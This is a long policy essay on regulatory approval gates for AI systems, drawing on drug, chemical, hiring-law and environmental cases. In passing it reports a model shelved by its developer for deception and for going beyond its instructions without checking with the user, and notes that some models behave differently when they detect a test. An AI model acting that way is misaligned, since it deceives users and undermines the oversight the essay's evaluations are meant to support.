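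They tried it on a model that used 99,492 records of diabetes patients. The model easily passed the test for consistent answers when the same facts were coded differently. It failed two other tests because its accuracy varied widely between groups of patients and because moving the cut-off score changed the decision for up to 49% of patients. A single overall accuracy score would have hidden both failures.

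The "inconclusive" verdict is useful because it forces the legislature to decide who bears the consequences when the evidence is unclear. For example, the retrained ranking software's result would be inconclusive against the four-fifths threshold.

A regulator also has to be careful about adding tests. If a safe product has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has only about a 36% chance of passing them all. Bellibatlu and colleagues adjust their verdicts for the number of tests. An approval gate would need to do the same to avoid rejecting most safe products by chance.

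The larger danger of a fixed limit is that a product can meet it and still work badly. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Epic's hospital software, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software passed internal benchmarks, but outside researchers who checked it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic later revised it.

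Cost-benefit analysis avoids that rigidity. The regulator estimates the good and the harm a product would do and approves it if the good is greater. It could allow a mediocre cancer detector in a region with no specialists and refuse the same detector in a city with many. But the estimates are imprecise, and an official under pressure to approve can always estimate a larger benefit. Cost-benefit analysis is therefore safer for setting limits in advance, when no company's product depends on the result.

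Safety cases suit products for which nobody can yet write a complete list of tests. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that each safety case concerns a particular setting and has to stand up to challenge. According to Stelling and colleagues, the argument in a safety case for a frontier model is typically that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm.

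The developer has to explain why its evidence supports its claim, not just list test scores. If the developer argues that its safeguards will stop hackers, a reviewer can ask who attacked the safeguards, for how long and with what tools. The reviewer can also see which claims would lose support if one test turned out to be faulty.

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 proposal, suggests that governments consider using safety cases to judge compliance with future regulation. Safety cases may not be ready for that use. OpenAI said in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings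 behaviour that is hard to predict; engineers, by contrast, have had decades to learn how aircraft fail.

A safety case also has no obvious threshold for failure, and a skilled writer can make a weak one persuasive. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the claims that every case must prove, refusing any case that leaves one unsupported, and paying a separate team to attack the argument. Where a claim allows a numerical limit, the regulator should set one. Anyone could then check the measurements for those claims, and officials could spend their time on the claims that need judgement.

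### How many tests a rare failure needs

If a model passes all *n* independent tests, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its true failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. This is because a model with failure rate *p* passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

A developer needs about 300,000 tests without a failure to show that a model fails at most once in 100,000 uses. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that rate allows 100 failures a day. That would be trivial if the failures were wrong train times, but disastrous if they were working instructions for a nerve agent. To show that the model fails no more than once a day, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

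A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 tests for the same limit of 1 in 100,000.

The time needed to check a model's answers depends mostly on whether a computer or an expert judges them. A computer can check 300,000 answers overnight if each is plainly right or wrong. If an expert has to spend ten minutes on each, the job takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

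The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 300,000 tests are really 3,000 questions, each reworded 100 times. If the model handles all the versions of a question alike, the developer has only 3,000 independent results, which support a failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000. At 10 million uses a day, that limit allows up to 10,000 failures a day.

Layers of protection can reduce the number of tests needed. If a model gives dangerous help at most once in 1,000 requests, and a separate filter misses at most one in 100 of those answers, the combined rate is at most 1 in 100,000. About 3,000 tests of the model and 300 of the filter, all without a failure, would support those two rates. But the developer can multiply the rates only if the model and the filter fail independently, and a request in an obscure language might well get past both.

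### How the costs of the two errors set the bar

No gate classifies every system correctly, so a legislature also has to decide how many unsafe approvals and how many wrongful refusals it will accept. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 100 are unsafe. The gate catches 90% of the unsafe systems and wrongly refuses 5% of the safe ones. It approves 10 unsafe systems and 855 safe ones, so about 1.2% of the approved systems are unsafe.

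A stricter gate might catch 98% of the unsafe systems but wrongly refuse 20% of the safe ones.

| Result for 1,000 systems | No gate | First gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems approved | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Safe systems refused | 0 | 45 | 180 |
| Total approved | 1,000 | 865 | 722 |
| Unsafe share of those approved | 10% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The stricter gate prevents eight more wrongful approvals and causes 135 more wrongful refusals. It is worth having if a wrongful approval does more than about 17 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That is probably not true of software that recommends films, but for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, the ratio could be thousands to one.

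The result also depends on how many of the submitted systems are unsafe. If only 10 of the 1,000 are unsafe, the first gate refuses about 59 systems, roughly 50 of them by mistake. The gate is just as accurate as before, but companies would see mostly wrongful refusals and would press for its repeal. If 500 are unsafe, almost 10% of the approved systems are unsafe, and the public would have good reason to distrust the label. A regulator can't know the share in advance, which is one reason to follow up on both approvals and refusals.

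Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, applied this reasoning to drugs. A conventional trial sets its threshold so that a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing. A looser threshold approves more ineffective drugs but rejects fewer effective ones. They used American data on the burden of disease to quantify the harm from each kind of error, then looked for the threshold with the lowest expected harm to patients.

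The working paper's best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no effective treatment, was 27.9%. A dying patient loses little by trying a drug that turns out not to work, but may lose years of life if the regulator rejects one that does. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2%. By this measure, the FDA's usual standard was too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

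The percentages depend on how the researchers weighed side effects against lost years. The direction of the result is more certain, because a single threshold for every disease can be right only if each of the two errors does the same amount of harm in every disease. With a lower threshold, however, doctors know less about each drug they prescribe.

The FDA has moved only partway towards such methods. It has drafted guidance on using Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier knowledge with new results, to provide the main evidence that a drug works. But the draft's first approach to setting a trial's success criteria is to match the conventional false positive rate (*FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, 2026).

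AI legislators could also vary the standard of evidence, but they should adjust how errors are weighed. A cancer patient bears the harm from both errors, so it makes sense to add the harms up. With software that ranks job applicants, the harms fall on different people, so adding them up could let large savings for employers justify discrimination against a small group. A regulator should first set a minimum level of protection for applicants and weigh the harms against each other only once that minimum is met.

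### What model evaluations can and cannot establish

A model evaluation is most convincing when the model succeeds at something dangerous. If it breaks into a well-defended test network, it has that ability. If it fails, it may still have the ability, because the testers may have used poor prompts or given it the wrong tools. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may eventually get out of it. Evaluations can also miss dangers because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

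Comparisons between two versions are also fairly reliable, since both face the same tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is good evidence of improvement, but the lower rate can still be unacceptable. Even if 54,000 independent tasks produced no flags, that would support an upper limit of only about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of serious misbehaviour.

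New kinds of harm are harder to test for than rare ones because testers have no list of them to sample from. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies concentrated on known categories of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and made almost no commitment to look for previously unknown ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for predicting misuse as still immature, partly because a frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically.

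Social harms often depend on how many people use a model and what they do with it. Researchers can measure in a laboratory whether a chatbot changes a volunteer's opinion in ten minutes, but this cannot show what happens to an election when campaigns run thousands of copies for a year. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and says monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than evaluations beforehand.

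That view is reasonable, though it also suits a company that wants to release its model. Legislators should conclude from it that an assessment that found no problems proves little about harms the tests did not cover. An approval should name the harms the regulator tested for, so that nobody can later present it as a finding that the model is safe in general.

### How developers set their own bars

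Developers set their own limits until a legislature does. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, describes three company policies that include conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are not good enough.

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI rated twelve such policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so the companies could have avoided much of the shortfall at the time.

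All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Seven scored zero on internal audit. It was often unclear who had the final say or a veto.

The ratings cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A careful company would score badly if its policy were brief, and a careless one could score well just because its policy was well written. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the wording matters a great deal for an approval gate, because a regulator can hold a company only to commitments specific enough to break.

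Some companies also tie their limits to what rivals do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since a company that held back alone would lose customers without removing the danger. But if every developer has the same clause, the least careful one can weaken the requirements for all of them. A legal minimum would prevent this, which is perhaps the best argument against letting companies set the threshold themselves.

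Developers already apply different safety standards. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right about their own models, but an outsider cannot tell without a common standard.

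Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership makes the final decision to accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees that decision. The people who decide whether to release a model are therefore also responsible for the company's income.

OpenAI's thresholds also work differently from the four-fifths line. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections. When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's leadership judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, so reaching Critical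 did not by itself block Astra's release.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Four weeks later, an internal assessment did stop a release. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping the release because of concerns its researchers raised during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

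OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking with the user. The company had expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A tendency to exceed instructions is especially dangerous in a product people buy to work unsupervised.

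OpenAI's decision to give up a product weeks before its debut is good evidence that a developer's own assessment can override its launch plans. The company was preparing to go public at the time and had reason to show investors steady progress.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, but had released the previous model even though it was dangerously good at hacking. An approval gate that measured only dangerous abilities, like the classified benchmark in Trump's executive order, could therefore have let GPT-6.1 Astra through.

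The standard the model failed is less clear. OpenAI describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control, which cover deception and unauthorised actions, as exploratory. The decision therefore probably rested on its staff's judgement of a set of results rather than on a fixed limit that a rival or a regulator could apply. Nobody outside the company could say whether OpenAI would have released the same model if it had shown slightly less deception.

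One refusal is also weak evidence of how often the process works. Outsiders would need to know how many models OpenAI assessed, how close the approved ones came to failing, and whether leadership ever overruled the Safety Advisory Group. A regulator could collect that information by requiring developers to file their release criteria before testing starts and report every refusal afterwards. The regulator could then use GPT-6.1 Astra's results to help set a limit on deception, and hold other developers to the same limit.

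## What to do when an assessment is incomplete

OpenAI had test results when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a regulator may have to decide with some of the evidence missing. The maker of the ranking software might forget to attach its bias test to its application for approval, or it might have tested for bias against women but not against older applicants. The regulator may also want to know whether employers treat the ranking as one opinion among several or simply follow it, which nobody can observe until employers start using the software.

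If the company has already run the bias test, it can send the missing report right away. Answering the question about older applicants requires new work, and an approval granted without it could be wrong from the start. Evidence about employers' habits can come only from actual use, so the regulator must either refuse the software permanently or let some employers try it without that evidence.

### Five possible responses

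| Response | What happens to the product | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the filing | Review does not begin | A required document is missing or describes a different product |
| Stop the clock | It stays off the market while review pauses | The company can soon answer a specific question |
| Refuse | It stays off the market until a new application succeeds | The gap concerns serious harm, and the company could have filled it |
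| Approve with conditions | Limited release, with the remaining evidence due by a date | Only use can supply the evidence, and early harm would be small and reversible |
| Approve and correct later | Full release | The gap is minor and a mistake is easy to undo |

Rejecting an incomplete filing takes the regulator little work and gives the company an early answer. Pausing the review saves a company with a nearly complete application from starting again, but it can also let the regulator block an application without issuing a refusal that the company could appeal. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, and an official with worse motives could use the same method against a company he disliked. A statute should therefore allow perhaps two pauses, each for a written question, and then require a decision.

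A regulator that approves first and seeks corrections later gives up most of its influence, as drug makers' poor record on promised studies suggests. The waivers that US agencies can grant themselves under memorandum M-25-21 have much the same weakness.

### Incomplete drug applications

The FDA has 60 days to decide whether a drug application is "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive review" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Filing an NDA and receiving an ANDA*, 2023). If it is not, the agency can send a refuse-to-file letter listing what is missing. The company can then fix the application or insist on a full review of the original version, which lawyers call filing over protest.

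In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021), Chahal, Mukherjee and two other FDA researchers studied the letters sent between 2008 and 2017. The agency refused to file 98 of 2,475 applications, or 4%. Most of its reasons were scientific, such as missing data on safety, effectiveness or manufacturing, and about 16% concerned legal or organisational defects. In about a quarter of the letters, the FDA noted that the company had ignored advice received before applying.

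Companies resubmitted 53 of the 98 applications, half of them within about six months, and the FDA had approved 38 by July 2019. Four companies filed over protest, and the FDA approved none of their drugs. I see no sign in these four cases that reviewers were rejecting good applications over trivial defects, though four cases are too few to prove much.

The check can delay useful drugs and may keep some off the market. Half of the 38 approvals came more than two years after the original application. Companies had still not resubmitted another 37 applications after a median of about six years. Some of those drugs probably did not work, while others may have been useful but small companies could not afford to study them further. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because companies disclosed only 16 of the 103 letters. An AI regulator that publishes its final refusals should also publish its refusals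 to file, with trade secrets removed.

### Chemicals sold with incomplete data

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, is known for the rule "no data, no market". According to Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), a company may sell a chemical in the EU only after registering it and supplying the information needed for safe use.

The BfR and the German Environment Agency checked 1,814 registration files from the first deadline, in 2010. They found that 58% failed at least one of seven requirements, such as data on whether the chemical breaks down in the environment or affects reproduction. Only one file met every requirement, according to the German environment ministry's *REACH Compliance*. The checkers could not reach a firm conclusion on the other 42%, often because the company had used data on a similar chemical or argued that a test was unnecessary.

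The German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020), from a later part of the project, gives figures that look much better, but it counts individual entries, and a file contains many of them. On average, 45% of entries complied, 24% did not and 31% were too complex to judge. If each of seven entries has an independent 10% chance of failing, about 52% of files will contain at least one failure. A regulator that reports only the share of acceptable entries can therefore make a set of mostly defective files look fairly sound.

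The European Chemicals Agency found similar problems. Its director of evaluation reported in BfR's *Mind the Gap* that 69% of more than 1,000 files checked by the end of 2013 were deficient, though the agency had not chosen most at random. Assent, a company that sells compliance services, says in *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data* that the agency asked for more information in 211 of 286 evaluations in 2018.

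These chemicals were on sale because the agency's first check confirms only that a company has filled in the required fields. It does not cover the quality of the data, and a company can fill a field with a reason for omitting a test instead of a result. The law required detailed checks of only 5% of files. A company with a poor file could therefore keep selling while the agency asked for better data. After criticism, the agency said it would extend its detailed checks to about 30% of registered substances by 2027.

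The German checks often found that a company had tested a different material from the chemical it registered. An AI developer can make the same mistake by testing an early version of a model and releasing a later one. A computer can confirm that a test report is attached, but a person should confirm that the report covers the version for sale, with the tools and safeguards customers will get. The person's check takes hours or days, so a regulator could do it for every frontier model instead of a sample.

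### New York City's missing hiring audits

On paper, New York City has a "no data, no market" rule for hiring software. Since July 2023, employers there have been allowed to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants they use the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The paper does not conclude that the other employers broke the law, because an employer without an audit may use no such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its system.

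Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their hiring software needs a bias audit. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can buy identical software and describe their hiring process differently, and only one of them will need an audit. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell how many are breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit may not need one. The paper "Null Compliance" uses its title phrase for this problem.

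Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above the four-fifths line. The software might be mostly fair, but employers with bad results might also have withheld them, since fines for a continuing violation would total at most about $547,500 a year and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

The agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law did little investigating. A state audit in December 2025 called its enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the agency. Timko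 and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that on one call, an operator told the supposed applicant to complain to the employer.

The agency replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. It accepted most of the auditors' recommendations but declined to look into why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations itself. This is a poor response because applicants usually do not know which software ranked them, so they have little basis for a complaint.

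A better law would require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses software to rank or reject applicants. The declaration would take an hour, and a missing one would be an obvious violation. An employer that claimed an exemption would have to describe how it uses the software, so the agency could compare its description with one from another customer of the same vendor.

### Frontier models released before their safety reports

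Frontier developers have also released models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report the following month. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying the model was not at the frontier. As in New York, the developer decided whether the requirement applied, though at the time it was only a voluntary promise.

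California now requires large developers to publish the report by release, but the EU's code allows some reports to be late. The best argument for the EU's extension is that a developer may have finished its tests but not the report. However, readers cannot tell whether a late report describes good tests finished before launch or tests that the company ran afterwards. An approval gate should require at least the results, the tested version and the reasons for the decision before release. The developer could polish the text later. The same deadline should apply to "experimental" and "preview" releases that anyone can join, because the label does not reduce the number of people exposed.

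### The oil that Surrey left out

An assessment can include every required document and still leave out an important question. The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). A developer wanted to produce oil for 20 years from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey. Its environmental assessment covered the greenhouse gases released at the site but not those from burning the oil. The county council accepted the assessment and granted permission.

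Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged the decision and won by three votes to two. The majority treated the question as one of cause and effect. If the project went ahead, someone would certainly burn the oil, and the council could estimate the emissions by an established method. The emissions were therefore effects of the project, and the assessment had to cover them wherever they occurred. The council could lawfully have approved the wells, but only after considering those emissions.

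The company warned, in effect, that an assessment would never end if it had to follow a product through every later use. The High Court had worried about steel, which manufacturers can turn into cars or aircraft that later burn fuel. The Supreme Court replied that steel has many possible uses, so an assessor might reasonably decide that no meaningful estimate is possible, whereas refining oil does not change its intended use.

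The same distinction is useful for AI. Employers will certainly use the ranking software to reject applicants, and the developer can measure its effect on different groups, so an assessment that omits that effect is defective. A general-purpose model is more like steel, but the comparison weakens once a developer has sold earlier versions. If the developer knows from its records that 5% of requests to the last model were for medical advice, it has evidence that people will use the next one for that too.

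Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that national governments should deal with emissions from burning oil, and that a local council should not decide a project based on its own views about those emissions. His concern is reasonable where another authority controls the later harm, but with AI there is often no such authority.

A year after the ruling, the operator had removed its production equipment from Horse Hill, but the council still had no final date for clearing the site, according to DrillOrDrop's *Horse Hill one year on* (2025).

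### Cancelling an approval or leaving it in force

When a court finds that an approval rested on an incomplete assessment, the product may already be in use, and cancelling the approval can then achieve little. This happened with the Dakota Access oil pipeline. The US Army Corps of Engineers did not write a full environmental impact statement before allowing the pipeline to cross under Lake Oahe, a reservoir that supplies water to the Standing Rock Sioux and other tribes. Oil began to flow in 2017.

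The D.C. Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, held that the Army Corps of Engineers had failed to answer serious expert criticism. For example, the Corps's worst-case scenario assumed that the pipeline's operator would detect a leak and close the valves in about 13 minutes. Experts had said that hours were more realistic, because large spills usually happen when several things go wrong at once. The Corps had also relied partly on safety data for the whole industry, although the tribes had criticised this operator's own record. The court compared this to renewing a dangerous airline's licence because airlines in general are safe.

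When deciding whether to cancel a defective approval, American courts weigh how serious the defect is and how much disruption cancelling it would cause. Dakota Access argued that the Corps would easily justify the crossing once it had completed the review. The judges said that when an agency has skipped a major step, the question is whether it can justify skipping that step. Otherwise, an agency confident of the outcome would have every reason to build before studying the effects. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that leaves out its biological weapons tests and says the model would surely have passed.

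The court upheld the cancellation of the permission but reversed an order to empty the pipeline, because the lower court had not made the separate findings that American law requires for an injunction. In *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, Boasberg (2021) later refused to grant an injunction because the tribes had not shown that irreparable harm was likely. The pipeline kept carrying oil across federal land without valid permission. The Corps did not publish even a draft of the missing statement until September 2023.

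A Scottish judge, Lord Ericht, found a better compromise for two North Sea fields, Rosebank and Jackdaw. After *Finch*, all parties agreed that the fields' approvals were unlawful because the assessments had left out the emissions from burning the oil and gas. According to the Judiciary of Scotland's *Petitions of Greenpeace Ltd and Uplift for judicial review* (2025), he cancelled the approvals but suspended the cancellation until ministers decided again, and prohibited any extraction in the meantime. Cornerstone Barristers' *Permission for New North Sea Oilfields Quashed* explains that the companies could continue preparatory work at their own risk. This avoided the disruption of immediately stopping complicated engineering projects, and prevented the emissions from production before ministers had considered them.

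MarineLink's *British Government Approval for Rosebank Oilfield Expected by End of Year* (2026) reports that the government approved Jackdaw in October 2026, about 21 months after the ruling. On 3 December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still promising a decision on Rosebank "soon", according to PoliticsHome's *Government Taking 'Extra Time' To Get Rosebank Decision Right, Says PM* (2026). Repairing the assessment was therefore more than a formality, though it did not stop Jackdaw.

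An AI statute should say that cancelling an approval ends public access to the model, so that no second lawsuit is needed. A court or regulator could let existing customers keep access if the omitted harm is minor and sudden withdrawal would hurt them, as it might hurt a hospital that depended on the model. The developer should take no new customers until it has completed the assessment. It could continue safety tests in secure conditions, much as the oil companies continued their preparations. If the omitted question concerns mass casualties, access should stop at once for everyone.

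### Makena and the study that came too late

Some evidence cannot be collected before release, or would take so long to collect that people would die waiting for it. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious conditions based on an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must usually confirm the benefit in a later trial. This "accelerated approval" gave patients earlier access to HIV drugs and to Gleevec, which turned a usually fatal form of leukaemia into one that many patients live with for decades.

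The best-known failure is Makena, a drug the FDA approved in February 2011 to prevent premature birth in women who had already had a premature baby. In a trial of 463 women, 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The FDA accepted later delivery as a likely sign of healthier babies and required a larger trial to confirm it.

The results of that trial, which involved about 1,700 women, came out in 2019. About 11% of the women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies in the treated group were no healthier. An FDA advisory committee voted nine to seven for withdrawal in October 2019, and the agency's drug centre proposed it a year later. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. Makena stayed on sale until the FDA withdrew it in April 2023, about four years after the trial that was supposed to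 confirm its benefit had failed.

The manufacturer argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, many of them in Russia and Ukraine. This was a fair scientific point, but the approval had helped to cause the problem, because American women who could get Makena from their doctors had little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. Once a product is on general sale, it can be hard to recruit the comparison group that a regulator needs to judge it.

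Other drugs besides Makena have had overdue evidence. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of them had at least one trial past its original completion date.

Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, must set the terms of the trial by the approval date, and receives a progress report every six months. It can also withdraw a drug by a faster procedure. The FDA must still act to remove a drug, and a company that opposes withdrawal can keep selling the drug during the procedure.

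### Pesticides approved on condition

US law lets the Environmental Protection Agency register a new pesticide while its maker finishes a required study, but only if the maker has not had enough time to produce the data since the agency first required them. The pesticide must also cause no unreasonable harm in the meantime, and its use must be in the public interest. The time condition is sensible because it denies early approval to a company that could have done the study but put it off.

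The EPA administered the scheme badly. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2013 that nobody could say how many conditional registrations the EPA had granted, because staff had used the label for many products that did not meet the legal definition. The EPA also had no reliable system for tracking whether companies had sent in the required data on time, so it could not enforce the deadlines.

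An approval condition agreed in advance can still work. In 2008 the EPA conditionally registered the insecticide flubendiamide after its makers agreed to give up the registration if the agency later found unreasonable harm. The EPA extended the original five-year term more than once, which weakened the deadline. In January 2016 it found that the chemical threatened small freshwater animals, and Bayer refused to give up the registration. The agency still cancelled it by the end of July, because the hearing mainly covered whether Bayer had broken the condition. The cancellation took six months, whereas the FDA took two and a half years to withdraw Makena after formally proposing to do so.

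### Terms for a conditional AI approval

An AI system should receive conditional approval only when the developer could not have produced the missing evidence earlier. The retrained ranking software would not qualify because of its inconclusive ratio of 0.85, since the company can run it on more old applications before selling it. It could receive conditional approval pending a study of whether employers follow the rankings too closely.

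Open models should never receive conditional approval, because their developers could not withdraw them if the later study found serious problems. Conditional approval is also unsuitable if one failure could kill many people, because the first users would be taking that risk for everyone.

While an assessment is incomplete, the regulator should limit the model's use so that the possible harm stays small. If a developer's tests support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, a limit of 20,000 uses should lead to no more than about 20 failures. A full launch of a popular model could lead to thousands of failures a day before the assessment is finished.

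A limited release can also provide the comparison group that researchers struggled to find for the Makena trial. If 120 employers want the ranking software, the regulator could let a random 60 use it for a year and ask the others to wait. Researchers would compare whom the two groups hire and record how often managers using the software overrule its ranking. The company should recruit the employers and agree on the measurements and pass mark before the approval takes effect. Otherwise, it could spend the first year designing the study, or choose a favourable measurement after seeing the results.

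The approval should expire automatically. In this example, the results might be due in month 14 and the approval might end in month 18. If the company sends nothing, the software goes off the market without a hearing like Makena's, which gives the company a strong reason to finish on time. If the company files a complete study by the deadline and the regulator is late, the same 60 employers could keep using the software until the regulator decides, so that the company isn't penalized for the regulator's delay. Any other extension should be granted only once, with published reasons.

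Automatic expiry could hurt customers who rely on a product, so officials may hesitate to enforce it. The cap on users reduces this risk, since 60 employers can return to their old hiring methods more easily than 60,000. Every customer should also know the expiry date before signing a contract.

The regulator should keep a public list of conditional approvals that shows the missing evidence, its due date and whether the study to provide it has begun. A developer with an overdue study should receive no further conditional approvals. For a frontier lab that releases several models a year, losing access to early release would probably matter more than a fine.

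## Detecting and deterring gamed assessments

An application can contain every required document and still mislead the regulator, because the company that prepared it wants approval. When approval depends on the assessment, improving the paperwork may be cheaper than improving the product. The maker of the ranking software could game its assessment in at least five ways.

| What the company manipulates | What it might do |
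|---|---|
| Scope | Describe the software as an office aid that has no influence on hiring |
| Sample | Run the bias test on ten sets of old applications and file the best result |
| Product | Test a version with a correction for bias and sell one without it |
| Assessor | Hire the certifier that has never refused anyone |
| Data | Alter or invent the test results |

### Shrinking the project and choosing the results

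A company can avoid assessment by keeping its product outside the rules that require it. Madrid rebuilt its M-30 ring road as a series of separate projects, and in 2008 the EU's highest court held that splitting a project cannot remove the duty to assess it if the parts together are likely to have significant effects.

Software is even easier to divide than a road. The hiring company could sell one program that reads applications, another that scores them and a third that sorts the scores, and describe each as a minor tool. A Canadian department that looks for one more "yes" to earn its score deduction does something similar on a smaller scale. A regulator can counter splitting by treating everything a company sells for one purpose as a single system, but this fails if the three programs come from three companies.

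The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on about two million of these contests and found that the site let a few developers test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025.

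A pass mark would be unreliable if a company could test many versions of a model and use whichever one passed. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a company that tests 27 equally unsafe versions has about a 75% chance of getting at least one pass.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, and they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show Cohere's model to relatively few visitors. They disclosed this and accept that private testing has honest uses, but they recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. For an approval gate, permanent records matter more than the limit. A company should be free to test as often as it likes, provided the regulator sees every result.

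### Testing something other than the product on sale

Meta also submitted a different model to Chatbot Arena from the one it released. The submitted version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, but the released version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Meta had tuned the submitted version to please human voters, and it gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons.

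Meta had called the model an "experimental chat version", so it did not completely hide the difference. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and they tightened their rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Scores on the site are close together, so a drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

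Chatbot Arena ranks models by popularity, and a misleading position on it mostly wastes customers' time. Under an approval gate, a developer that swapped the tested model for another in the same way would be selling a model that no assessor had examined.

Volkswagen gamed emissions tests by fitting diesel vehicles with software that detected a test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 such vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

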